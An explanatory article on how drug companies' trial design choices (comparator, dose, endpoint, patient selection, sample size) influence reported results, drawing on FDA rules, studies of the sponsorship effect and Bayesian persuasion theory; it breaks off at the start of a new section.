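# How drug companies' choices of comparator, dose, endpoint and sample size shape clinical trial results

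## How does a drug trial work, and which parts of it does the sponsor decide?

A clinical trial is an experiment that measures what a drug does to people, usually by giving it to one group and something else to a similar group. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) rely on trials to decide which drugs may be sold, and doctors rely on them to choose between approved drugs. The sponsor is the company or other body that pays for a trial and is responsible for its design and conduct. The sponsor is usually a drug company. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) puts industry's share of trials at an estimated 70 percent, based on work from 2018.

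The sponsor writes the protocol, the document that sets out who may enter the trial, what they will receive and what the staff will measure. A regulator can block the trial, an ethics committee can refuse it, and doctors can decline to recruit patients for it, but these are mostly powers to stop or amend the sponsor's plan.

### From the first volunteers to phase 3

Suppose a company has a new tablet for preventing heart attacks and strokes in people who have already had one. After laboratory and animal tests, it files an investigational new drug application with the FDA. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, the company may start the trial 30 days later unless the FDA orders a clinical hold, which blocks or suspends the trial. An ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board) must also approve each study and continue to review it. In the European Union, national regulators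 and ethics committees authorise trials, while the EMA offers scientific advice and later reviews the application to sell the drug.

Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, either healthy volunteers or patients. The company gives them increasing doses and monitors how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear. The company writes the dosing plan itself. The FDA's review at this stage focuses on participants' safety, and the company can wait until its annual report to tell the agency about design changes that do not affect critical safety checks.

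In phase 2, the company tests the tablet in patients with the disease, usually no more than several hundred, to see whether it seems to work and which short-term side effects are common. The company also uses the early trials to choose a dose. From phase 2 on, the FDA judges scientific quality as well as safety, and it can also put a trial on hold if it is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". But the company chooses those objectives. If it wants to show that the tablet beats a placebo, the plan is not deficient merely because doctors would rather know how the tablet compares with what they already prescribe.

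Phase 3 trials usually enrol from several hundred to several thousand patients and supply most of the evidence on benefit and harm that the regulator weighs. The trials on which an application mainly rests are called pivotal trials. The investigators, the doctors who run the trial at each hospital or clinic, enrol patients, give the treatment and record what happens. A few senior investigators may help design the trial, but most receive a finished protocol. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage trial at $35 million, again from 2018 sources. Prasad and Makary (2026), both senior FDA officials when they wrote *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single pivotal trial.

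### How to read the result

Suppose the company's phase 3 trial has 8,000 patients, who all keep taking their usual heart drugs. A computer randomly assigns 4,000 of them to the tablet and 4,000 to a placebo. Because of this randomisation, the two groups differ only by chance in age, severity of disease and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The 4,000 on placebo are the control group, and their treatment, a placebo on top of usual care, is the comparator. Blinding means that neither patients nor staff know who is taking the placebo, so their expectations cannot affect the symptoms patients report or the care staff give.

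The primary endpoint is the measurement used to judge the treatment, and the company names it in advance. Here it is a heart attack or stroke within two years. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 patients on placebo (10 percent) have one, compared with 320 of the 4,000 on the tablet (8 percent).

The relative risk is 8 divided by 10, or 0.80, which the company will probably advertise as a 20 percent reduction. The absolute difference is two percentage points, so 50 people must take the tablet for two years to prevent one event. A hazard ratio is similar to the relative risk but compares the rate of events over time, so it depends on when patients have heart attacks as well as whether they have them. In this trial it would be about 0.79 if the rates held steady.

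The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the tablet did nothing. Here it is about 0.002, well under the usual cut-off of 0.05. The 95 percent confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the relative risk, it runs from 0.70 to 0.92. If researchers repeated the trial many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true value about 95 percent of the time. A drug with no effect can still pass the p-value cut-off by chance. Prasad and Makary calculate that it would pass a single trial 250 times in 10,000, and two trials in a row about 6 times in 10,000.

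Power is the probability that a trial detects a real effect of a given size. If the tablet cuts the risk from 10 to 8 percent, a trial of 8,000 patients has about an 88 percent chance of a significant result. With 2,000 patients, the chance is about 35 percent. The smaller trial would probably report "no significant difference", even though the tablet is equally effective in both.

### What the company must prove

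To sell the tablet in the US, the company needs what the law calls substantial evidence of effectiveness. Experts must be able to conclude from adequate and well-controlled investigations that the drug "will have the effect it purports or is represented to have", according to the statute quoted in FDA's draft guidance for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The FDA must also find that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks when doctors use it as the label directs.

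The company normally has to show that its tablet works, but not that it works better than the drugs already on sale. The FDA accepts a trial in which the tablet works better than a placebo as strong evidence. But if an existing drug prolongs life, it is unethical to give the control group only a placebo. The company must then either test its tablet against that drug or, as in the example, give the drug to everyone and add either the tablet or a placebo.

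In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced that the FDA would by default expect one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of the two trials it had traditionally expected. The June draft guidance explains how companies could meet that standard.

Testing can continue after approval, in what is called phase 4. The FDA can require further safety studies as a condition of keeping the drug on the market, and the company can run trials of its own choosing. Some of these look for new uses or unexpected harms, and others are meant to supply sales material. Oostrom cites a trial that Merck ran after its painkiller was approved, to show that the drug, Vioxx, caused fewer stomach problems than an older one, naproxen. Merck's chief scientist placed the trial among "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

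### How the FDA comments on a design beforehand

The FDA has its best chance to influence a phase 3 trial before the trial starts. Any sponsor may ask for an end-of-phase-2 meeting. The company sends its plan and protocols at least a month ahead, and the two sides try to agree on the objectives and design of particular studies. The FDA records any agreement in the meeting minutes. Under the eCFR rules, a trial that follows the agreement counts as sufficient in objective and design for approval, unless a significant scientific development intervenes. The agency's ordinary comments, however, are "solely advisory", and the company may go ahead with its plan unchanged unless the FDA orders a hold.

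A special protocol assessment is more formal. In this voluntary procedure, which dates from 1997, the company asks the FDA to agree to its protocol before a trial begins, and the agency aims to respond within 45 days. According to FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), an agreement covers critical elements such as entry criteria, dose, endpoints and planned analyses, though not every detail, and it does not guarantee approval. It does give the company some protection, because the FDA may go back on an agreed element only if a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness, comes to light after the trial has begun.

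The FDA's drug centre had issued more than 1,000 agreements under this procedure by 2016, according to Valentine and Varond's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty*. The agency says it ends fewer than 1 percent of them, according to Pink Sheet's *Special Protocol Assessment Draft Guidance Adds Biosimilars, Not Much Clarity*. Pink Sheet reported that the FDA withdrew its agreement for ANCHOR, a trial by the company Amarin, because it no longer accepted a fall in triglycerides, a type of blood fat, as a stand-in for lower cardiovascular risk. A company that fails to get an agreement can still start the trial, as CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments* explains.

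Companies have good reason to follow the agency's advice even though it isn't binding. The same agency will rule on the application later, and few companies want to spend tens of millions of dollars on a trial that its reviewers have already criticised. But the discussion is mainly about whether the trial can show that the drug works and is safe enough to sell. Many different designs can do that, and some will make the drug look better than others.

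### Five choices and the rules that bear on them

The comparator, dose, endpoint, patients and sample size chosen in the protocol strongly influence the tablet's results. US rules address all five, but much of what the FDA asks for is in guidance documents, where the agency defines "should" as a recommendation, not a requirement.

FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), the regulation that defines an acceptable trial, recognises five kinds of control: a placebo, no treatment, another dose of the same drug, an active drug, and historical records of similar patients. The FDA tells ethics committees in *Drug Study Designs* that it has no general preference among these, and explains why a placebo can be the better scientific choice. When a trial finds no difference between a new drug and an old one, both may have worked, or neither. Antidepressants and painkillers often fail to beat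 a placebo in a given study, so a tie between two of them proves little. A company that aims for a tie must also set a noninferiority margin, the amount by which its drug may be worse. The 2026 draft recommends a control group whose treatment reflects the current standard of care. Within those limits the company proposes the comparator, and it can leave out the strongest rival. Prasad and Makary acknowledge that critics have faulted the FDA for allowing comparisons with drugs that Americans no longer take.

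The rules on dose mostly require disclosure. The protocol must state how the company will determine the dose, the maximum it plans to give and how long each patient will take the drug. Neither the protocol rules nor the regulation on acceptable trials prescribes a dose for the company's drug or for a rival drug in the control group, though an active control must be a "known effective therapy".

The FDA gives more guidance on endpoints. The regulation calls for "well-defined and reliable" methods of assessing patients' response, and the agency must judge the effect to be clinically meaningful. In the draft, the FDA prefers a clinical endpoint, one that reflects how patients feel, function or survive, where feasible. It will also accept a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or imaging measure that stands in for those outcomes, if the company can justify it scientifically. The company still chooses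 among acceptable measures, decides which events to count together, and proposes how long to follow the patients.

The regulation requires adequate assurance that the patients have the disease under study. The FDA can also halt a trial in a life-threatening disease if it excludes men or women who could have children on the grounds of a possible risk to their fertility or offspring. Beyond that, the agency mainly makes recommendations, namely that entry criteria should reflect the people who will eventually take the drug and that exclusions should have a scientific justification. The company sets the age limits, decides which illnesses to exclude, and chooses the countries and clinics where it will recruit.

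The regulation requires the protocol to estimate the number of patients but doesn't set one. In the draft, the FDA expects a stand-alone trial to have enough power to show the benefit convincingly. The agency can also ask for a larger or longer trial if too few people have taken the drug for long enough to judge its safety. A company therefore has good reason to work out carefully how many patients it needs to show a benefit. Each patient beyond that number adds to the trial's cost and to the chance of finding a harm. The trial of 8,000, for example, could easily miss a side effect that occurs in one user in 5,000.

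## Do trials paid for by a drug's maker favour that drug?

Trials funded by a drug's maker produce good results for the drug more often than trials with other funding, and their authors recommend the drug more often. The gain in a drug's reported performance when its maker funds the trial is called the sponsorship effect. Its apparent size depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

### The Cochrane review

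The usual reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It covered 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Favourable efficacy results were 1.27 times as common in the company-sponsored studies (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and favourable overall conclusions were 1.34 times as common (1.19 to 1.51). So if 60 in every 100 studies with other sponsors had favourable efficacy results, about 76 in every 100 company-sponsored ones would.

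These ratios describe how often a drug wins, not by how much. Nineteen of the papers looked at the size of the effect, but Lundh and colleagues couldn't combine them because their results varied too much and they reported their data too differently. Larger trials have more statistical power, so if companies run them more often, their drugs will win more often even if the effects are no larger.

The review had little evidence on harms, because only four papers had compared them. The ratio was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so company-sponsored studies might report favourable safety results anywhere from about a third less often to almost three times as often as other studies.

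Lundh and colleagues also checked whether the company-sponsored studies were less rigorous. Reviewers usually judge this with a risk-of-bias checklist, which covers how the researchers generated the random sequence, whether staff could foresee the next patient's assignment, and how many patients the researchers lost track of. The company-sponsored studies scored about the same as the others on most items and better on blinding, so the flaws these checklists measure can't explain the gap. The checklists mainly test whether a trial gives a sound answer to the question it was designed to answer. A well-blinded trial that compares a new drug with too low a dose of an old one can therefore pass every item.

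The way a study is written up may also favour the drug. Conclusions matched results less often in company-sponsored studies than in other studies (ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98).

### Antipsychotics that beat each other

A count across all of medicine mixes many kinds of trial, so it is more revealing to check whether the winner between two rival drugs changes with the sponsor. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) did this for second-generation antipsychotics, the newer schizophrenia drugs sold by competing companies, in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*.

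Heres and colleagues found 42 reports of head-to-head trials, which compare two active treatments. Drug companies had put money into 33 of them. The researchers excluded one of these because the company had no say over the data, and two more because the reports had no abstract. In the remaining 30 abstracts, they replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and blanked out the doses. A psychiatrist and an internist, neither of whom knew who had funded the trials, then rated each abstract on a six-point scale according to which drug did better.

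The two raters agreed on the winner in all 30 abstracts, and in 27 it was the sponsor's drug. Of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts, 19 favoured the sponsor's drug. If each abstract had been equally likely to favour either drug, the chance of 27 or more wins for the sponsors would be about 4 in a million. However, the scale had no score for a tie. A drug that was "about equal" to its rival but had some minor advantage counted as the winner, so some of these wins may have been narrow. The raters also judged the abstracts' wording, not the underlying data.

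Reports of trials comparing olanzapine with risperidone tended to favour olanzapine when its maker, Eli Lilly, paid for the trial, and risperidone when its maker, Janssen, paid. Two drugs can't each be better than the other overall, though each can be better at a certain dose, in certain patients or on a certain measure. Oostrom's 2024 paper also compares trials of the same drugs under different sponsors.

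Two members of the team then read the full reports for features that might have helped the sponsor. The most obvious was dose. By the mid-1990s, several studies had suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement disorders without working any better. Some rivals' trials nevertheless allowed up to 12 mg, while risperidone's maker, Janssen, used 2 to 6 mg in its own. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which ruled out the 20 mg dose that Heres and colleagues considered the most effective. The speed of dosing could also matter. Doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone in steps, but not that of olanzapine, so patients on olanzapine may spend more of a short trial at the full dose.

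Entry criteria may also have favoured the newer drugs. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some of the newer drugs were compared with it, so some patients in those trials could already have tried it without success. The reports seldom said whether the researchers had excluded these patients, in whom risperidone would be likely to do badly again.

Some trials aimed only to show noninferiority, meaning that the sponsor's drug was not worse than its rival by more than a set margin. A few set a very loose margin. In two of these, the drug could pass if it kept just over 60 percent of the rival's effect. If the rival lowered a symptom score by 20 points, for example, the sponsor could call its drug "noninferior" as long as the data ruled out an improvement of less than about 12 points.

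Some papers also described the sponsor's good results in detail but put the bad ones in a brief sentence at the end or left them out. In one case, the standard analysis, which carries forward the last score of each patient who drops out, showed no significant difference between the drugs. The report instead featured an analysis of only the patients who still had data, which did show a significant difference.

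Heres and colleagues wrote that there was "no proof" that any of these features had influenced the results, and that only repeating the trial without the suspect feature could test this. They thought most of the features were subtle and did not reflect an attempt to mislead. The two readers knew who the sponsor was and were looking for choices that would favour it, so they may have missed ones that worked against it.

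### Statins

Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, looked for the same pattern in trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. They collected 192 randomised trials, published between 1999 and 2005, that compared a statin with another statin or with a different kind of drug. When a trial compared two statins, they called the newer one the test drug. Otherwise, the test drug was the statin.

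Industry funding as such made no clear difference to whether results favoured the test drug. This is consistent with sponsors favouring their own products, because "industry" includes the makers of both drugs, whose interests conflict. Bero and colleagues also compared the 95 trials that declared industry funding by which company had paid. When the test drug's maker had paid, the odds of a result favouring that drug were about 20 times as high, after adjustment for factors such as blinding and sample size. The odds of a favourable conclusion were about 35 times as high.

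Odds ratios this large are easy to misread as how many times more often the drug won. If the test drug won 10 percent of the trials its maker had not funded, an odds ratio of 20 would mean that it won about 69 percent of the trials its maker had funded, or about seven times as often. The estimate is also very imprecise, with an interval from about 4 to 93, but even an odds ratio of 4 is a large effect.

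Trials with adequate blinding were less likely to favour the test drug, regardless of who funded them. Of the 192 trials, 70 disclosed no funding source, so the comparison between companies leaves out more than a third of them.

### Does the gap persist?

These trials are now more than 20 years old, and journals and regulators have since tightened their rules on registration and disclosure, but sponsors still get favourable results most of the time. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) covers 600 trials, 409 of which had some industry funding. The conclusion favoured the sponsor's product in 89 percent of those 409. The figure was 92 percent when industry was the only funder and 80 percent when it shared the cost. Flacco and colleagues (2015) found in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry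 sponsored* that company sponsors also almost always get a favourable result in head-to-head trials.

A win rate of 89 percent is hard to interpret by itself because doctors and researchers probably cite successful trials more than failures, and Siena and colleagues had no independent trials of the same products for comparison. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, Gazendam, Slawaska-Eng and colleagues (2022) compared industry-funded and independent trials of biologics, drugs that come from living organisms, published in three leading medical journals from 2018 to 2020. The main result was positive in 85 percent of the industry-funded trials and 67 percent of the independent ones. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they separated trials with an active comparator from those with a placebo or no comparator. But this subgroup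 analysis is weak evidence, because the main comparison included only 24 independent trials and the subgroup percentages are inconsistent with the overall ones.

Company-funded and independent trials also differ in many ways other than funding. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing trials within the same meta-analysis, which pools trials of the same treatment for the same condition. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight investigations of this kind, covering 2,725 trials. They calculated a ratio in which a figure below 1 means that commercially funded trials show larger benefits. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so there was no clear difference.

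The eight investigations differed in what they recorded, however. Some recorded only who paid for the trial, and these gave a ratio of 1.06. Others recorded whether the funder could influence the trial, for example its design or analysis. These gave a ratio of 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), which means that trials at high risk of such influence exaggerated the benefit by about 12 percent. Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, but they say the finding needs confirmation. The guideline on trial protocols, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, makes a similar distinction: industry funding is associated with favourable conclusions, but the evidence that it is associated with larger effects is "less certain".

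A larger project called COMFIT has assembled 4,936 trials for the same purpose. A conference abstract by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (2022), gave a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), based on about a fifth of the data. By contrast, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* (2023) puts the ratio for cardiovascular trials at 1.01, or no difference, but only 12 percent of those trials lacked industry funding, which left few for comparison. Trials without industry funding are also scarce in cancer research. *In Cancer Trials, Federal & Industry Sponsors Play Complementary Roles* (2026), an analysis from the US cancer research network SWOG, found that companies sponsored 82 percent of the 11,681 trials it covered.

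Comparisons within a meta-analysis are limited too, because they match trials that address nearly the same question. They therefore tend to miss any advantage a company gains by choosing the question. If a company tests its drug against a placebo and a university tests it against the best existing treatment, the two trials will normally end up in different meta-analyses.

### Four explanations

Few researchers dispute that company-funded trials favour the sponsor's drug more often, but they disagree about why. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) quotes Lisa Bero, the senior author of the Cochrane review, as calling it "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that nobody has identified a clear mechanism and that researchers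 should drop the idea of a funding bias. Bero had already acknowledged at a workshop that studies of this type show that the bias exists but not how it comes about, according to the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023).

There are four main candidates, and several could be at work at once.

Companies may test better drugs than independent researchers do, because late-stage trials are so expensive that companies have a strong reason to drop weak candidates first. Gazendam and colleagues point out that industry funds trials only for the drugs most likely to succeed. Independent researchers may be more willing to test a drug that is unlikely to work, or an old one that no company has a reason to promote. Company-funded trials would then produce favourable results more often, even if every trial was fair.

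Companies may also design their trials in ways that favour their drugs, through their choice of comparator, dose, endpoint, patients and sample size. Staff could then run the trial impeccably and report it in full, and the result would correctly answer a question that suited the sponsor.

Bias may also enter after the protocol is finished, when the company conducts the trial or analyses the data. Staff may follow up some patients more carefully than others, or statisticians may choose the method that gives the result more favourable to the drug. Companies can often influence this stage. In a survey that Bero described to the workshop, 73 percent of academics who had led industry-funded trials said that the sponsor took part in the data analysis, and 92 percent said that it took part in the design.

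Finally, companies may publish selectively. If a company runs ten trials and publishes only the six that went well, journal readers will see only successes, even if all ten trials were fair and competently run. A company can also publish a trial but replace its original endpoint with one that gave a better result. Bero and her collaborators found both practices when they compared a company's internal documents on gabapentin, which it had tested for nerve pain, with its published papers on the drug. Seven of the 19 trials were never published.

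## What does economic theory predict a sponsor will choose to test?

If companies design trials to favour their own drugs, it should be possible to predict which designs they will choose. Economists model this situation as Bayesian persuasion, in which an interested party chooses a test to influence someone else's decision and must disclose the result, whatever it is. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) use the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report everything to the judge. Their numerical example applies equally to a company and a regulator.

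### The best trial for a company that needs approval

Suppose a company and a regulator both think a new drug has a 30% chance of working. The regulator will approve the drug if it puts that chance at 50% or more after the trial. This threshold makes sense if approving a useless drug is as bad as rejecting a useful one. The company wants approval whether or not the drug works. The regulator knows how the company designed the trial, and why, and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

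If 30 of 100 such drugs work, a regulator with no trial results approves none of them, because each drug's 0.3 probability of working is below the 0.5 threshold. With a trial that always shows correctly whether a drug works, the regulator approves the 30 that do, so the company has a 30 percent chance of approval.

The company can do better with a less accurate trial. Suppose all 30 working drugs pass, and so do 3 in 7 of the 70 useless ones, which is another 30. Then the chance that a drug works, given that it passed, is

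(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

which is just enough for approval. The company now wins 60 percent of the time.

No other trial gets more drugs approved. If 31 useless drugs passed, only 30 of the 61 passing drugs would work, and the regulator would reject them all. Each working drug that passes allows one useless drug to pass with it, so if a working drug failed, the company would lose two approvals. In general, when the starting probability is below the threshold, the company's best chance of approval is the starting probability divided by the threshold, here 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

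The regulator interprets the trial results correctly. Its belief ends up at 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and at 0 in the other 40 percent, which averages to the 0.3 it started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging requirement is the only limit a rational audience places on the company's choice of test. But the company's trial doesn't make the regulator right more often. With no trial, it rejects all 100 drugs and is right about 70. With the company's trial, it correctly approves 30 and correctly rejects 40, so it is again right about 70. A fully revealing trial would have made it right about all 100.

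### The best trial for a company that might be selling a harmful drug

Suppose instead that the drug is already on sale, and that the company and the regulator both put the chance that it causes serious harm at 0.1. The regulator will restrict the drug if its estimate rises to 0.25. If nobody learns anything more, the company keeps all its sales.

A test can only make things worse for the company. A perfect test would lead the regulator to restrict 10 drugs in every 100. If a less accurate test flagged all 10 harmful drugs and 30 of the 90 safe ones, a flagged drug would have a 10/40, or 0.25, chance of being harmful, and the regulator would restrict all 40. The company therefore can't do better than a test that reveals nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that an uninformative test is optimal if there is no information the interested party would want to share.

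Instead of refusing to run a safety test, the company can run one too weak to change the regulator's decision. A 0.1 chance of harm means odds of 1 to 9, and the regulator's threshold of 0.25 means odds of 1 to 3. To raise the odds to the threshold, a result must be at least three times as likely with a harmful drug as with a safe one. Suppose a small trial would produce an alarming result for 20 percent of harmful drugs and 10 percent of safe ones. An alarming result would raise the chance of harm to only about 0.18, and a reassuring one would lower it to about 0.09, so the regulator would do nothing in either case.

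So a company with the same motives in both cases should want a fairly informative trial of benefit and an uninformative trial of harm, because the regulator responds differently to a lack of evidence about benefit than to a lack of evidence about harm.

### Why companies change the question instead

No regulator would accept a trial that passes 3 in 7 useless drugs. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the FDA accepted a single trial, it usually wanted a p-value of around 0.005. Even at the ordinary 0.05 cut-off, only about 2.5 percent of useless drugs would pass. A trial with that cut-off and 90 percent power would pass 27 of the 30 working drugs and about 2 of the 70 useless ones, so the company's chance of approval would be about 29 percent instead of 60 percent.

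But the 2.5 percent limit applies only to the question being tested. Suppose doctors want to know whether a new blood pressure drug prevents more heart attacks than the one they already prescribe. Of 100 candidates, 30 prevent more heart attacks. Another 30 lower blood pressure more than a placebo does, but prevent no more heart attacks than the existing drug. The last 40 do nothing. If the company tests whether each drug lowers blood pressure more than a placebo, the first 60 will pass, even if there are no statistical errors. Doctors would have wanted 70 of the drugs to fail, and 30 of those have passed. That is 3 in 7, the company's ideal rate from the first example, and the company has reached it without changing the p-value threshold.

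Regulators can also dictate some of the tests and leave others to the company. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (Su, Subramanian and Schoenebeck, 2021) analyses a two-phase trial in which the company designs the first phase, and the result determines which of two fixed tests the drug faces in the second. If one of the fixed tests is uninformative, the company does as well as it would with complete freedom, because it can design the first phase so that the other test no longer matters.

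The model's main assumption is that the company can't distort or hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider medical research an especially clear example of this, since companies must register a trial before enrolling anyone and must submit the design to the FDA. They also show that the outcome is the same if the company can withhold some results, as long as the regulator knows which trial took place and can verify whatever the company reports. This argument fails if nobody knows that the trial took place, which is one reason to treat selective publication separately.

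The model also assumes that the company knows no more about the drug than the regulator does. Other economists and statisticians drop this assumption. In an example from *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), a company that knows its drug is useless can pay $10 million for a trial that it has a 5 percent chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million and doesn't run the trial, but if approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to make $40 million and does. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) also lets the company choose the size of the trial. A company whose drug is worse than existing treatment picks the smallest trial allowed, since it can only pass by luck, and adding patients would raise the cost and make a lucky pass less likely.

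### Choosing the patients

A company can also influence the result through its choice of patients. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that an evaluator sometimes learns more from hand-picked results than from the same number of random ones.

In the simplest version of the model, each patient's outcome is the drug's effect, which is the same for everyone, plus the patient's underlying health. The researcher knows the underlying health of a pool of patients and gives the drug to the healthiest. The evaluator sees only the treated patients' outcomes, but knows the size of the pool and expects the researcher to pick the healthiest.

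Suppose the researcher treats the healthiest of ten patients, and health follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The evaluator expects that patient to be about 15 points healthier than average, and so subtracts 15 points from the outcome. That patient's health is still uncertain, but its standard deviation is only about 6 points, compared with 10 for a patient chosen at random, so the evaluator gets a more precise estimate of the drug's effect.

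Whether a larger pool of patients helps the evaluator depends on how health is distributed. If health follows an exponential distribution, in which a few patients do far better than the rest, the standard deviation rises from 10 points to about 12, and the evaluator learns less. Let F(x) be the proportion of patients whose health is below x. When the evaluator sees one outcome, a larger pool always helps if log(−log F(x)) is a concave function of x, and always hurts if it is convex. If it is a straight line, as in the Gumbel distribution, selection raises every outcome by a fixed amount, so the evaluator can subtract that amount and learn as much as before.

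A 2018 version of the paper applies this to a trial in which the researcher subverts randomisation by giving the drug to the healthiest patients and the old treatment to the sickest. If patients' health follows a bell curve, an evaluator who knows about the manipulation is better off than with honest randomisation. If the evaluator doesn't know how many patients the researcher chose from, the benefit shrinks and can become a loss. The researcher can also lose if the evaluator was already inclined to approve the drug, because better information leads to more rejections and the researcher has spent resources searching through patients for an advantage that the evaluator discounts.

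This is only partly reassuring, because steering healthy patients towards the drug is misconduct. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2017), an earlier paper by Di Tillio and colleagues, compares it with two other manipulations: recruiting patients in whom the drug works unusually well, and running several experiments but reporting only the most favourable. An evaluator who needs strong evidence before approving gains from the biased assignment but loses from the other two. Using information about patients' underlying health to assign them removes some of the noise from the comparison between groups, whereas success in hand-picked responders is weak evidence that the drug works in other patients. Only a lenient evaluator, who approves unless the evidence is clearly bad, gains from the recruitment of likely responders, because failure in those patients is strong evidence against the drug. However,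 recruiting likely responders is the only one of the three manipulations that a sponsor can do openly in its protocol.

All of these results assume that the evaluator correctly allows for the researcher's motives. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* tested the model in the laboratory. Participants playing the researcher behaved as predicted, but those playing the evaluator deviated significantly. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample, although in theory they should sometimes lose. If real doctors and regulators also discount sponsored results too little, companies have more reason to tilt their trials than the theory implies.

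### When doctors, insurers or rivals demand more than the regulator

Approval doesn't guarantee sales, so a company may choose a stricter trial than approval requires. Suppose that in the first example approval alone is worth $100 million, but insurers will pay for wide use, worth $1 billion in total, if they are at least 90 percent sure that the drug works. The lenient trial, which has a 60 percent chance of approval, is worth $60 million on average. In a stricter trial, all 30 working drugs pass but only about 3 of the useless ones do, so the chance of approval is 33 percent and the trial is worth about $333 million on average. The company will choose the stricter trial even though it nearly halves the chance of approval. If wide use were worth less than $180 million, the company would choose the lenient one.

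Doctors can have a similar effect on safety testing. Suppose they won't prescribe the drug with a 0.1 chance of serious harm until that chance falls to 0.05. Without new evidence, the company would lose its sales, so it has a reason to run an informative safety test. Out of 100 such drugs, its ideal test would clear all 90 safe ones and almost half of the 10 harmful ones, which is as many harmful ones as doctors would tolerate.

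A company has reason to collect stronger evidence at the start if it expects a rival to run its own trial. In the first example, the evidence is only just enough for the regulator to approve the drug, so slightly unfavorable results from a rival's trial could reverse the decision. Bates and colleagues add that lawsuits and reputational damage deter companies from putting forward weak drugs.

The effect of outside pressure also depends on how the company's rewards rise with other people's confidence in the drug. The company does best with a fully revealing trial if each extra bit of confidence is worth more than the last, and with a trial that reveals nothing if each is worth less. In one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbying group funds a study to influence a politician who can set a policy anywhere on a scale. The group pays for either a fully revealing study or none at all, depending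 on how closely its interests match the public's. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with the finding that industry-funded studies favour industry. They suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that funders may distort results afterwards, or that the rewards may differ from those in the example. The rewards certainly differ in drug approval, because approval is a yes-or-no decision.

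### Predictions for each design choice

The predictions below apply to a company that needs approval, faces a fixed false-positive rate, and has no buyers who demand more than the regulator does.

| Choice | What the company should do | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Use a placebo where the regulator allows it, and otherwise a rival that the drug can beat | Companies often pick the strongest rival when nobody insists on it |
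| Dose | Give its own drug at the dose that does best on the chosen measure, and the rival at a dose that works less well or causes more side effects | A drug gets the same dose whether its maker or a competitor runs the trial |
| Endpoint | Choose whichever acceptable measure the drug is most likely to improve | Companies measure survival or heart attacks when the regulator would accept a laboratory result |
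| Patients | Recruit people who are likely to respond and unlikely to suffer side effects | Trial patients resemble the drug's eventual users even where no rule requires it |
| Size and length | Enrol enough patients to show the benefit, but too few, or for too short a time, to reveal a rare or slow harm | Companies volunteer for trials large enough to confirm a harm that could cost them sales |

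Most of these designs also have innocent explanations. A placebo-controlled trial may be scientifically better, a laboratory measure gives an answer years sooner, and Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) note that information is costly to produce, so even a disinterested sponsor would limit how much it gathers. Frequent use of placebos or small trials is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

A better test of the theory is whether trial designs change when the incentives change but the drugs do not. The theory predicts that the dose of risperidone will depend on whether its maker or a rival is paying for the trial, as it did in some of the antipsychotic trials that Heres and colleagues examined. It also predicts that companies will run large safety trials when a regulator makes them a condition of sale, and seldom before, and that they will compare their drugs with stronger rivals in markets where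 insurers refuse to pay without such a comparison. If designs stayed the same when incentives changed in these ways, that would be evidence against the theory, however favourable the results were to the sponsors.

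## Against what is the drug compared, and who decides?

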